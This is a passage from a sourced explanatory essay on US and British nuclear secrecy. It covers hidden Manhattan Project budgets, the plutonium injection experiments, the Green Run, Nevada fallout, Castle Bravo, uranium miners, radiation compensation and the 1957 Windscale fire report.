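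Quist explains convincingly that most of the people who could have criticised or improved the work were already part of the Manhattan Project, and at Los Alamos they could talk to one another. The project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists of the United States and Britain, along with many refugees from Germany, Austria and Italy.

After the war the AEC tried to keep such a community going. It drew up standard distribution lists so that classified reports reached the laboratories that could use them. Its scientists had classified journals, and conferences for people with clearances. American fusion researchers held one in Denver in 1952, where they could compare results from several laboratories. They could not compare results with Soviet researchers until 1958.

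The AEC also released much of the work. Quist records that in 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. From 1948 the directors of the AEC's laboratories could publish reports in certain fields without asking headquarters, if they found no Restricted Data in them. Anyone could read the released papers, but only people with clearances could read the rest. That was a smaller handicap in 1944, when the project employed most of the experts, than after many of them had returned to universities and other countries had built up their own nuclear research.

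## What did Congress and the public not know, and why was it withheld?

Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for, and the project's leaders planned this early on. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, asked President Roosevelt for about $400 million to move from studying a bomb to building one. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush wanted money that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion.

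Bush feared that a secret shared with Congress would leak. According to Wellerstein, Bush was especially afraid that no committee would believe an atomic bomb was more than science fiction. Secrecy therefore protected the project from rejection by Congress as well as from the enemy.

### Paying for the bomb

By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than the Army could divert from other budgets. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Congress voted $800 million for it that year in a military spending bill, under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the phrase meant. War Department officials had asked them to hide the money and discourage questions, and Edmondson found no questions about it in the record of either house. One senator got a call an hour before the secret briefing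 telling him not to let his staff know where he was going.

The War Department put off the few members of Congress who became suspicious. Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into waste in war spending, wanted his committee to inspect the plutonium plant near Pasco, Washington. The department refused, and the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* reports that Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman did learn roughly what the project was for and told a constituent, so Wellerstein concedes that Bush's fear of leaks may have been justified.

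In February 1945, Congressman Albert Engel demanded to inspect the sites, and Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, had to deal with him. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, reported that the project had already spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people. Engel told him that an appropriations committee had a duty to find out what the money was for. Patterson replied that the project was vital, that eminent scientists and capable companies stood behind it, and that he did not know its nature himself. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Engel might have learned from it that the Army had overpaid for a road, but he could not have judged whether the project was worth its cost.

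The bomb cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate. Wellerstein cites a watchdog group's claim that ordinary military projects often exceed their estimates by as much, so the overrun could have happened without secrecy. But secrecy denied Congress the chance to decide whether to take the risk at all. That was defensible in the middle of a world war, but the practice continued afterward. The Federation of American Scientists regards the project as the model for later secret programmes with hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

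Nuclear weapons spending later became mostly public. In 2011 the official estimate of spending over the next decade was about $200 billion, and a rival estimate was $700 billion. The two sides disagreed about how much large projects would end up costing, and Wellerstein found that classification had very little to do with the gap.

### How many bombs?

After the war, the number of bombs was so secret that officials avoided writing it down. When the AEC's commissioners briefed President Truman in April 1947, their written report left the number blank, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, told him aloud. Truman was shocked to learn that the country had parts for about a dozen bombs, none of them assembled. Most of the military staff drafting war plans that relied on atomic attack did not know the number.

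At first, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, partly because some members did not want the responsibility of knowing. Early in 1949 its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, publicly asked whether the government should disclose the number, since Congress was voting on bombers and bases without knowing how many bombs there were.

There was a good case for keeping the size of the stockpile secret when it was tiny, because a rival who learned the number would have had less reason to fear it. But the secrecy also let American officials overestimate their own strength, and the government could have hidden the number from Moscow while sharing it with the people who wrote the war plans. The case for secrecy weakened as the stockpile grew into the tens of thousands, yet the government did not release a nearly complete series of annual totals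 until 2010, when it reported 5,113 warheads as of September 2009.

Voters lacked information about Soviet strength too. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy claimed that the United States was behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this, but his opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, could not use it. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, thinks the silence may have affected a very close election. The government withheld the evidence to conceal how it had been gathered, not because of the Atomic Energy Act.

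### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet test of August 1949 set off a dispute over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. At the end of October, all eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build one.

Their objections were practical and moral. The design then under discussion might not work, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990) explain in *The H-Bomb* that making its fuel would have meant making fewer ordinary atomic bombs. Six members added that such a weapon might become an instrument of genocide, and that the United States could set an example of restraint in war by not building it. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil in any light and wanted to invite other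 countries to join a pledge not to build it.

Three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed an immediate programme. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean supported one, as did McMahon and the military chiefs, who feared that the Soviet Union would get the weapon first. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense. On 31 January 1950, after a meeting of a few minutes, he ordered the work to continue.

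The public knew about the argument over the hydrogen bomb because a senator had mentioned the bomb on television in November and newspapers had followed up. But outsiders could not read the advisers' objections until their report became public in 1974, after the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of hydrogen bombs.

Within months of Truman's order, calculations showed that the proposed hydrogen bomb design would not work. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the calculations could have been done earlier, because the data were already available. A wider group of physicists might have insisted on them. But secrecy was only part of the problem. The advisers had clearances and had raised technical doubts, and Truman overruled them. Scientists also found a workable design in 1951, so an open debate about the first one might only have postponed the decision.

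Secrecy had a clearer effect on what people believed afterwards. News of Klaus Fuchs's espionage helped win support for the hydrogen bomb programme, and in March 1950 Truman ordered an all-out effort. Many people came to believe that Fuchs had given the Soviet Union the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Bethe refuted this in a history he wrote in May 1952, but it was top secret. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a copy, with deletions, more than thirty-five years later.

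### The Joint Committee as overseer

Congress tried to oversee secret work by letting a few of its members see nearly all of it. The Joint Committee had nine members from each house and a staff with clearances, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both houses. From 1954, the committee also had to approve new AEC plants before the appropriations committees could fund them.

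In their 1963 study of the committee, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal called it probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. Its members pressed for more bomb production and for the hydrogen bomb, protected the career of Hyman Rickover, who was building the Navy's nuclear submarines, and attacked Strauss for moving too slowly on power reactors. In 1957 they held long public hearings on fallout.

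Critics came to see the committee as the AEC's partner. When the two disagreed, the committee usually wanted the AEC to do more, and faster. It met largely in private, its leading members were enthusiastic about nuclear technology, and it did not make public the AEC's reactor accident study of 1964–65. Congress took away the committee's powers in 1977 and then abolished it.

The Joint Committee could compel the AEC to act but seldom wanted to restrain it. Secrecy only partly explains this, because committees that oversee farming or public works also grow close to the agencies they fund. But in those fields, other legislators and outside experts can read the same documents and object. On nuclear weapons, members of Congress outside the Joint Committee mostly had to rely on what it told them.

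### Eighteen patients and a memorandum

Officials could usually point to an enemy as the reason for these secrets. In the AEC's medical files they wrote down other reasons.

Between 1945 and 1947, Manhattan Project researchers injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it, so that they could protect workers who handled the metal. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and other government radiation experiments, and gave them access to files that were still secret. The committee's final report, the 1995 *ACHRE Report*, concluded that the patients could not have benefited medically and were probably never told so. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any of them. It accepted that the results still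 help to protect workers, but judged the experiments unethical.

Secrecy kept the patients and their families from finding out about the experiments, but it did not cause the experiments. Doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without asking them, including in research that had nothing to do with weapons.

*The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how the AEC came to withhold a report on two of the patients. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing the report because the declassification rules already allowed everything in it. Two months later an AEC declassification officer refused. The officer thought the patients had probably consented but found no record of it, and warned that publication could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". In March the AEC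 reclassified the report. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory tried again in July, arguing that release would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused, saying the experiments had not been meant to treat anyone.

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned these objections into a general instruction. His memorandum, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), barred the release of any document that "refers to experiments with humans and might have adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits, and told officials to classify such documents as secret. Until at least April 1949, the AEC's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical reports before declassification. The Advisory Committee found a note in which the insurance staff worried that one study "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

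The AEC's leaders said publicly that only national security justified secrecy in science. In 1947 the agency's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote rules requiring that future experiments have the patient's informed consent and some hope of medical benefit. But officials then used those rules to decide which past experiments to make public. The plutonium injections had met neither condition, so officials kept them secret.

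The main scientific report on the injections was unavailable to the public until 1971. Two years later, researchers examined survivors for a follow-up study without telling them its purpose. AEC officials also misled relatives of patients who had died by describing the study as connected with past treatment, a lie that no classification rule required.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded in its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* that the government had kept information about human experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, and because it feared that public misunderstanding would endanger its programmes. It found that in a few cases this secrecy had denied people the chance to seek redress, and recommended that they or their families receive a personal apology and compensation.

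Although the evidence about motive is unusually direct, Haywood may not have been breaking any rule. The Advisory Committee found that the classification guidelines the AEC inherited allowed officials to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security. It also acknowledged that some officials may have sincerely equated bad publicity with a threat to security. A 1951 presidential order limited classification under its rules to national security, but according to the Committee, officials reportedly still cited public relations as a reason for withholding details of the injections in the early 1970s.

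The injections were not typical. The committee identified nearly 4,000 government radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, most of which used small doses of the kind researchers still use. It found that from about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of such research. It also thought that some secrecy about related military work had been justified.

The harm to the patients' families came mainly from bureaucratic self-interest, but classification made that self-interest easier to act on. A private hospital afraid of a lawsuit might also have hidden its records, but it could not have classified them or relied on a system that kept wartime documents closed until an official agreed to open them.

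The committee thought the greatest harm from the experiments and secret releases of radiation might be the distrust they left behind. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board similarly warned in *Responsible Openness* that decades of secrecy across the Department of Energy had eroded the confidence of the public and its elected representatives, which made the department's own work harder.

### Why courts seldom help

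The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives anyone the right to request government records. Hirsch and Mathews used it to get Bethe's history. Two of the Act's nine exemptions cover classified information. Exemption 1 applies to information properly classified under a presidential order. Exemption 3 applies to information that another statute requires or allows the government to withhold, such as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act.

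In an early case under the Freedom of Information Act, Patsy Mink, a congresswoman from Hawaii, and 32 colleagues sued for documents about an underground nuclear test planned for an Alaskan island in 1971. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1973, holding that once an agency had classified a record by the proper procedure, judges could not review whether it should be secret. Congress changed the law the next year. Judges can now decide that question for themselves and read the documents in private, and the agency has to justify withholding them.

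In practice, judges rarely overrule an agency that withholds information as classified. They consider predictions of harm to national security speculative, and they doubt they can make them better than officials can. An agency usually wins if it submits a reasonably specific sworn statement and nothing suggests bad faith. The person requesting the document must also argue about its contents without having read it. Quist, writing in about 2002, knew of only one case in which an appeals court had upheld an order to release information that an agency claimed was classified. It dated from 1995 and concerned the FBI.

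Restricted Data is harder still to obtain. Under Exemption 1, a court can ask whether officials classified the information properly, which includes whether its release would cause harm. Under Exemption 3, a court traditionally asks only whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it. Since the Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" on its subjects, a record on them usually meets this test, even if the information is old or harmless. Quist notes that some courts had begun to apply a single standard to both exemptions, but most of the cases he reviewed did not involve nuclear information. The 2009 executive order automatically declassifies most other secrets after 25 years unless an exemption applies, but this rule does not cover Restricted Data.

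### How much is secret, and what does it cost?

The last full set of official figures covers fiscal year 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, estimated the cost of classification that year at about $18.4 billion. Agencies reported roughly 49 million decisions to classify. In nearly all of them, someone had put information that was already secret into a new document or email.

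Both figures cover the whole government, and neither shows how much of the total is nuclear. The count of decisions is an especially poor guide to nuclear secrecy, because Restricted Data needs no such decision. The cost estimate covers items such as guards, computer security and background checks. It leaves out the harm from wrong decisions by officials who were not allowed to see the relevant information, which Quist includes in his own list of costs.

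## How were releases of radiation in the United States kept from the people exposed?

If people near a plutonium plant or a test site are warned of a radiation release in time, they can reduce their exposure by staying indoors, not drinking local milk or leaving. During the early Cold War, many Americans got no such warning. Some of the information was classified, but officials also kept quiet about hazards that no secrecy rule covered, and sometimes they told people there was no danger. A warning would have prevented much of the harm in some of these cases and very little in others.

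### The Green Run

On the night of 2–3 December 1949, staff at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released a cloud of radioactive gas. The Air Force wanted to know how far away its instruments could detect such a plant, so it could estimate Soviet plutonium production. Dissolving used reactor fuel to extract plutonium gives off radioactive iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Hanford normally let the fuel cool for 90 days or more and cleaned the gas with scrubbers. For this test, called the Green Run, workers used "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off.

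GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) puts the recorded release at about 7,800 curies of iodine-131 (curies measure radioactivity), about twice what the planners had predicted. A later recalculation raised the figure to about 11,000. The weather was also worse than planned, and the cloud lingered nearby. Iodine on plants temporarily reached up to 400 times Hanford's limit for permanent contamination, and in animals' thyroids it reached about 80 times the limit.

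The AEC, the Air Force and General Electric, which ran Hanford, had agreed on the plan in October. They told the public nothing. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, reported that month that the risk to personnel had been "negligible", but that his safety staff would resist a repetition.

The secret lasted until February 1986, when the Department of Energy responded to activists by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. Reporters and residents found references in them to the Green Run. The government declassified most of the test report in 1989, but the Air Force was still withholding several passages in 1993.

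The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that any health effects were too slight to distinguish from other causes of disease. Hanford's routine work had released far more iodine, nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947, when the plant was rushing to produce plutonium and had no scrubbers. GAO cites preliminary estimates that infants downwind may have received doses above modern limits in those years by drinking milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Scientists did not yet know that milk was the main route, so even a warning in the 1940s would have left out the most useful advice. In 2002, a federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had been young children near Hanford found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, though it could not rule out a small effect.

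Classification kept the Green Run from the people exposed. It had a real purpose, since the Soviet Union might have hidden its plants better if it had known how the Air Force meant to find them. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments pointed out that the government can keep the purpose of a release secret without hiding that there is a risk. The committee could not judge whether that was possible in 1949. The intelligence benefit also seems to have been small. A 1952 AEC report on ways to detect plutonium plants mentioned the Green Run only in a list of uses of a particular instrument.

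Officials hid Hanford's routine pollution partly by deception. In 1946 two security agents took Karl Herde, a biologist at the plant, to nearby farms and introduced him as an expert from the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to test a device for measuring animals' health while checking their thyroids for iodine. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing, but Hanford issued no warning about the fish until many years later. Officials feared bad publicity, and feared that contamination figures would let outsiders work out how much plutonium the plant made. The second fear could justify withholding the figures, but advice not to eat the fish would have revealed much less.

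After the Green Run was discovered, investigators found several hundred other secret releases. Los Alamos used radioactive lanthanum in 244 explosions between 1944 and 1961 to test bomb components. The laboratory made no concerted effort to tell the neighbouring Pueblo people, some of whom had worked there, until 1994. At Dugway, in the Utah desert, the Army scattered radioactive metal in 65 tests of weapons meant to contaminate land. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel, worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the metal. He proposed a low-key public announcement, but officials refused. A briefing for President Truman described the risk as negligible but warned that the public might react badly because it did not understand radiation.

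### The fires at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, northwest of Denver, made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and it is most dangerous when people inhale fine particles. On 11 September 1957 a fire started in a sealed cabinet for handling the metal and spread to the filters that were supposed to keep plutonium out of the exhaust. Smoke carried some plutonium beyond the site. The plant's managers knew the filters had burned, but the AEC told the public that the fire had spread no significant contamination.

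A much more destructive fire on 11 May 1969 drew the attention of outside scientists. Edward Martell, a chemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in nearby Boulder, wanted to know whether plutonium had escaped. The AEC would not test the soil, so he and his colleagues collected their own samples. They found much more plutonium east of the plant than fallout from weapons tests could explain. The AEC confirmed their measurements but said that most of the plutonium had come from drums of contaminated oil, not the fire. The drums had leaked onto the ground for years without the public's knowledge, and the wind had spread the contaminated soil.

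A reconstruction of past exposures, done for Colorado's health department in the 1990s, identified the 1957 fire and the leaking drums as the main sources. It estimated a small added risk of cancer even for the most exposed neighbours, but the estimate was very uncertain because the records from 1957 were incomplete. Very little plutonium seems to have escaped in 1969. A prompt warning in 1957 might have kept some people out of the smoke, and soil tests in the years that followed could have revealed the leaking drums sooner.

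Secrecy about the plant's work made the AEC's reassurance hard to check from inside the plant. But the law did not stop a chemist from digging up soil outside the fence, and for twelve years after the first fire, outsiders did not check mainly because they had little reason to.

### Fallout from Nevada

The government could not hide the atmospheric tests it held in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, because people could see the flashes from far away. Officials sometimes warned people about fallout. On 19 May 1953, when fallout from a test called Harry reached St. George, Utah, they asked residents to stay indoors for a few hours. But the AEC's general message was reassuring. In a 1957 booklet, it told people living near the test site that the best thing to do about fallout was not to worry.

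Congressional hearings in 1979 made previously classified documents public. In 1982 Congress ordered a study of iodine-131 from the nuclear tests, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Questions and Answers on the NCI Fallout Report* (1997), but the institute did not publish results until August 1997. Classification does not explain that delay, which came from a health agency long after the tests.

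The study covered 90 tests and nearly every county in the United States. It estimated that the roughly 160 million people then living in the 48 contiguous states received an average of 2 rads to the thyroid, according to CancerNetwork. A rad measures the radiation energy that tissue absorbs. Children received more because they have smaller thyroids and drink more milk. IEER, a research and advocacy group, estimates that children received an average of 6 to 14 rads, and 27 to 112 rads in the 24 most contaminated counties.

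The Los Angeles Times (2003) reports the institute's estimate of 11,300 to 212,000 resulting thyroid cancers, with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much radiation people received or how strongly a given dose raises the risk. The National Academies reviewed the study and found its methods generally reasonable and its estimate of the total dose sound. But for most tests, scientists had measured fallout directly at only about 100 places nationwide, so the reviewers thought the county figures were probably too uncertain to show what any one person had received. Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, and these cases are few compared with cancers from other causes.

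Much of this exposure could have been avoided without cancelling any tests. Milk made into powder or cheese and stored for two months would have lost more than 99 percent of its iodine-131, and farmers could have fed cows on stored hay. IEER, which campaigns on the subject, argues that the AEC knew about contaminated milk during most of the years of testing. This fits the presidential committee's finding that scientists came to understand soon after 1949 that milk could expose people to fallout. After Eastman Kodak complained in 1951 that fallout was spoiling its photographic film, the AEC agreed to tell film manufacturers where fallout was likely to land, but it gave dairy farmers and parents no comparable warning. The number of cancers such a warning would have prevented depends on how many families could have followed it, but some of these cancers resulted from misleading reassurance as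 well as from the tests.

### The sheep and the court

The most thorough public examination of the AEC's candour about fallout concerned the deaths of sheep in 1953. That spring about 11,700 sheep were grazing north and east of the test site. According to Christensen (1982), the federal judge in *Bulloch v. United States*, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died that spring and summer. Two of the first veterinarians to investigate, Robert Veenstra and Robert Thompsett, thought radiation had contributed. On 6 January 1954 the AEC announced that it was "evident" that radioactivity was not responsible.

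The ranchers sued in 1955. The next year, Judge Christensen found the government negligent because it had neither warned the herders nor tried to find out where the sheep were. But he ruled against the ranchers because the government's experts overwhelmingly blamed cold, malnutrition and disease.

After the 1979 hearings, the ranchers asked Christensen to set aside his judgment, and in 1982 he concluded that government representatives had committed fraud on the court. They had not told him about experiments at Hanford in which pregnant ewes ate iodine-131. In one group of nine lambs, four were stillborn and the rest were about half the normal weight, and the ewes had too little milk. A government veterinarian had described the Utah sheep in very similar terms. The AEC's published report mentioned the lamb experiments only in footnotes.

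Christensen also found that officials had pressured witnesses. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian helping to prepare the defence, sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing his opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. When the ranchers asked whether anyone had concluded that fallout was a possible cause, the government answered that it knew of nobody connected with its investigation who had "now" concluded this.

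An appeals court reversed the finding by five votes to two. Seth (1985), writing for the majority in *Bulloch v. United States*, held that the ranchers could have obtained all the evidence before the first trial. They had read the veterinarians' changing reports and had called one of the investigators as their own witness. Seth also stressed that the Utah ewes did not have the thyroid damage that iodine had caused in the Hanford ewes. The two dissenters replied that Christensen had watched the witnesses testify and was entitled to decide whom to believe. They thought that if the government had tried to make the lamb experiments hard to find, it did not matter whether more diligent lawyers could have found them.

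The thyroid evidence is a strong argument against iodine as the cause of the deaths, but a weaker one against Veenstra's view that several kinds of radiation had added to the strain on pregnant animals already in poor condition. Neither side can now settle the question, because the ranchers had disposed of the dead sheep before the first investigators arrived.

The reversal left the finding of fraud without legal force. But even on the majority's account, the ranchers would have had to follow up footnotes in a field where, as Christensen put it, the AEC had "a virtual monopoly of knowledge". That monopoly hurt them more than the classification of any single document did. Christensen had also remarked at the first trial that concealing fallout strong enough to kill animals would endanger the people living in the area.

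### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for the United Nations. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and fallout drifted east over inhabited atolls. On Rongelap, about 100 miles away, children played in the white, powdery fallout. The Navy did not evacuate the islanders until about two days after the test, when many already had radiation sickness. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its 23 crew members fell ill.

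Ten days after the test, the AEC announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had unexpectedly received some radiation, but that they had no burns and were well. Many of them soon developed burns. The *Lucky Dragon* reached port on 14 March, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, responded that the boat must have been inside the danger zone, although it had been outside. The AEC did not publish an account of how far the fallout had spread until February 1955, when it reported that about 7,000 square miles had been dangerously contaminated. The agency had some reason for secrecy, because the fallout contained clues to the bomb's construction. But once Japanese scientists had analysed the ash from the boat, the delay mostly kept the information from the public.

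Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that radiation would account for about 55 percent of all cancers among the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll. Across the Marshall Islands, they expected all the American tests there to cause about 170 extra cancers, or 1.6 percent of all cancers there. Both estimates depend on reconstructed doses, and the first covers a very small group.

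Most of this harm came from the explosion and from the decision not to evacuate nearby atolls in advance. The misleading statement of 11 March came too late to affect the first doses. A radio warning on the day of the test could have reduced them by allowing the islanders to shelter indoors and avoid open water supplies. Officials added to the exposure in 1957 by reassuring the people of Rongelap that they could go home. The islanders lived with the remaining contamination until 1985, when they left because they feared for their health.

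### The uranium miners

Failure to warn people about radiation probably killed more uranium miners than members of any other group for which there is a reliable count, although secrecy law played the smallest part in their case. From the 1940s, thousands of men, many of them Navajo, mined uranium in the American Southwest for the weapons programme. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that decays into particles that lodge in the lungs. Doctors had known for decades that miners in similar mines in central Europe often died of lung cancer.

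In 1950 the U.S. Public Health Service began studying the American miners. Its doctors needed the mining companies' permission to enter the mines and agreed not to alarm the men. They measured the radon and examined the miners, but did not warn them about lung cancer. The presidential committee contrasted the miners with chemists at Los Alamos who had accepted a radiation risk "knowingly and willingly". Families were not warned about the dust either. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes how the children of Howard Billiman, an Arizona miner, ran to hug him when he came home in work clothes covered in yellow dust.

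By 1990 lung cancer had killed about 410 of the roughly 4,100 miners in the study. Researchers would have expected about 75 deaths without the radon. Smoking raised the risk for many of the men, but it cannot explain most of a difference that large. This estimate is much firmer than those for fallout because researchers followed named individuals and had measurements from the mines.

The Public Health Service published early findings in 1952, so the hazard was not classified, but few miners read such reports. The AEC bought all the ore but said it had no authority over mine safety, which it left to the states. Fans could have removed most of the radon at modest cost, yet the federal government set no limit that applied to all the mines until 1967. Telling the miners would have let them demand ventilation or look for other work, though some had few other jobs available. Much of the harm came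 from the failure to warn them and to require fans, and declassifying documents would have prevented very little of it.

### Compensation

Miners and people living downwind of the Nevada tests sued in the 1970s and 1980s and lost, mainly because American law protects the government from claims over its policy decisions. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act as an alternative to lawsuits. Claimants have to show that they lived or worked in a listed place at the right time and later developed a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation caused the disease, which would usually be impossible.

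The law expired in June 2024, and Congress renewed and expanded it on 4 July 2025. The Justice Department's web page *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014, since updated) explains the new rules. Downwinders, or their survivors, now receive $100,000. The eligible area includes parts of Arizona and Nevada and all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, the site of the first atomic test in 1945. A new category covers people who lived near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Alaska and Kentucky.

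The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 04/20/2026* (2026) lists about $246 million under the renewed law by that April. By 17 November, the department had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 claims, and the total had passed $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026). Under the old law, downwinders alone had received about $1.37 billion. These sums are a poor measure of the harm because the programme pays for many cancers that would have occurred anyway and gives nothing to people outside the listed places.

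The downwinder category covers only exposure from atmospheric weapons tests, so it excludes people exposed by Hanford or Rocky Flats. The Marshall Islands have a separate settlement with the United States from the 1980s. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that Guam's delegate to Congress introduced a bill in August 2026 to widen the law again. People have until the end of 2027 to file a claim under the current law.

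## What did Britain conceal about the Windscale fire?

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale (now Sellafield), a plutonium plant on the coast of north-west England. British officials acted far sooner to protect the public than American officials had after the Green Run, and they published a detailed account within a month. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, which stayed secret for thirty years.

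### The fire

Windscale's two reactors, or piles, were large blocks of graphite with channels for uranium fuel. Britain built them to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. By 1957, Pile No. 1 was also making tritium, a form of hydrogen, for the hydrogen bomb. The government wanted the tritium quickly, before an international agreement could stop nuclear testing. Staff warned that the materials burned easily, but production went ahead.

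Fans blew cooling air through the piles and up chimneys 120 metres high. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research centre, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and the air carried radioactive material out. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, insisted on filters anyway. The chimneys were too far along for filters at the base, so builders put them at the top, and sceptical engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies". During the fire the filters caught about 95 percent of the radioactive dust, but iodine vapour escaped.

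The fire began during a Wigner release, a procedure meant to make the pile safer. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape in a sudden burst of heat. To prevent this, operators occasionally warmed the graphite so that the energy came out gradually. Britain had designed the piles before its engineers knew about the problem. Because the United States cut off information in 1946, they had to learn about it largely by themselves, although the Americans did warn them that a sudden release could start a fire.

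On 8 October, during Windscale's eighth Wigner release, the operators heated the pile a second time while parts of it were still getting hotter. Their instruments did not measure its hottest parts. The heat probably burst one or more of the aluminium cans around the fuel, and the exposed uranium began to burn. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, climbed to the top of the pile and estimated that about 120 fuel channels were on fire. Workers tried to push the burning fuel out with steel rods and then pumped in carbon dioxide, which had little effect. The next morning they used water, despite the risk of an explosion, and the fire went out after Tuohy switched off the fans.

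The pile released about 49,000 curies of iodine-131, more than four times as much as the Green Run. Officials tested local milk and banned its distribution across an area that grew to about 500 square kilometres. According to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024), officials chose a limit for iodine in milk that they calculated would keep a child's thyroid dose below 20 rads. The ban lasted about six weeks in the worst area, and some three million litres of milk went down drains. The ban roughly halved the total dose to people in the surrounding county. The highest dose staff measured in a child was 16 rads, which suggests that some children still drank contaminated milk.

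### From the full report to the White Paper

The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, appointed a committee of inquiry on 15 October. Its chairman, Sir William Penney, led the Authority's weapons group, which used Windscale's plutonium. The committee interviewed 37 people and finished a 31-page report on 26 October. The committee blamed the accident mainly on the second heating, which the operators had applied "too soon and too rapidly". It praised how staff had fought the fire and thought harm to anyone's health most unlikely, but strongly criticised the Authority's equipment and organisation.

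Members of Parliament demanded the findings on 29 October. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, Frank Anderson complained that many hours had passed before the public knew about the fire, and said people in West Cumberland had no confidence in Penney's committee. Another member, George Brown, wanted a second inquiry under someone less closely involved. Macmillan asked them to wait, and said the report was very technical and hard for a layman to follow.

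The Authority wanted to publish the full report, but Macmillan refused. On 8 November he presented a White Paper, a government document for Parliament, and told the House of Commons that he wanted MPs to have "the fullest possible information". Hansard (1957) shows that he said openly that the White Paper contained a "less technical version" of the report, which Penney's committee had prepared itself. The White Paper also included the committee's findings on protecting workers and the public, comments from independent medical experts, and an annex explaining why the same accident could not happen in Britain's new nuclear power stations.

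The government made the full report public in January 1988, and a scientific journal reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017). It conveys the danger much more vividly than the White Paper did. It describes how the fire changed on the evening of 10 October from a glow to yellow flames and then blue ones. It also explains the choice managers faced. Water might cause an explosion that would blow out the filters, or might restart the chain reaction, but if the graphite got much hotter than 1,200°C, the whole pile might ignite.

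The two documents differ less on the cause of the fire. Nuclear Engineering International calls the public version "expurgated" but concludes that it summarised the findings faithfully. The BBC's *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire* reported at the time that the inquiry had blamed human error, poor management and faulty instruments, so the public heard some criticism of the Authority. Macmillan mainly withheld the detail readers needed to judge how bad the management had been and how much worse the fire could have become.

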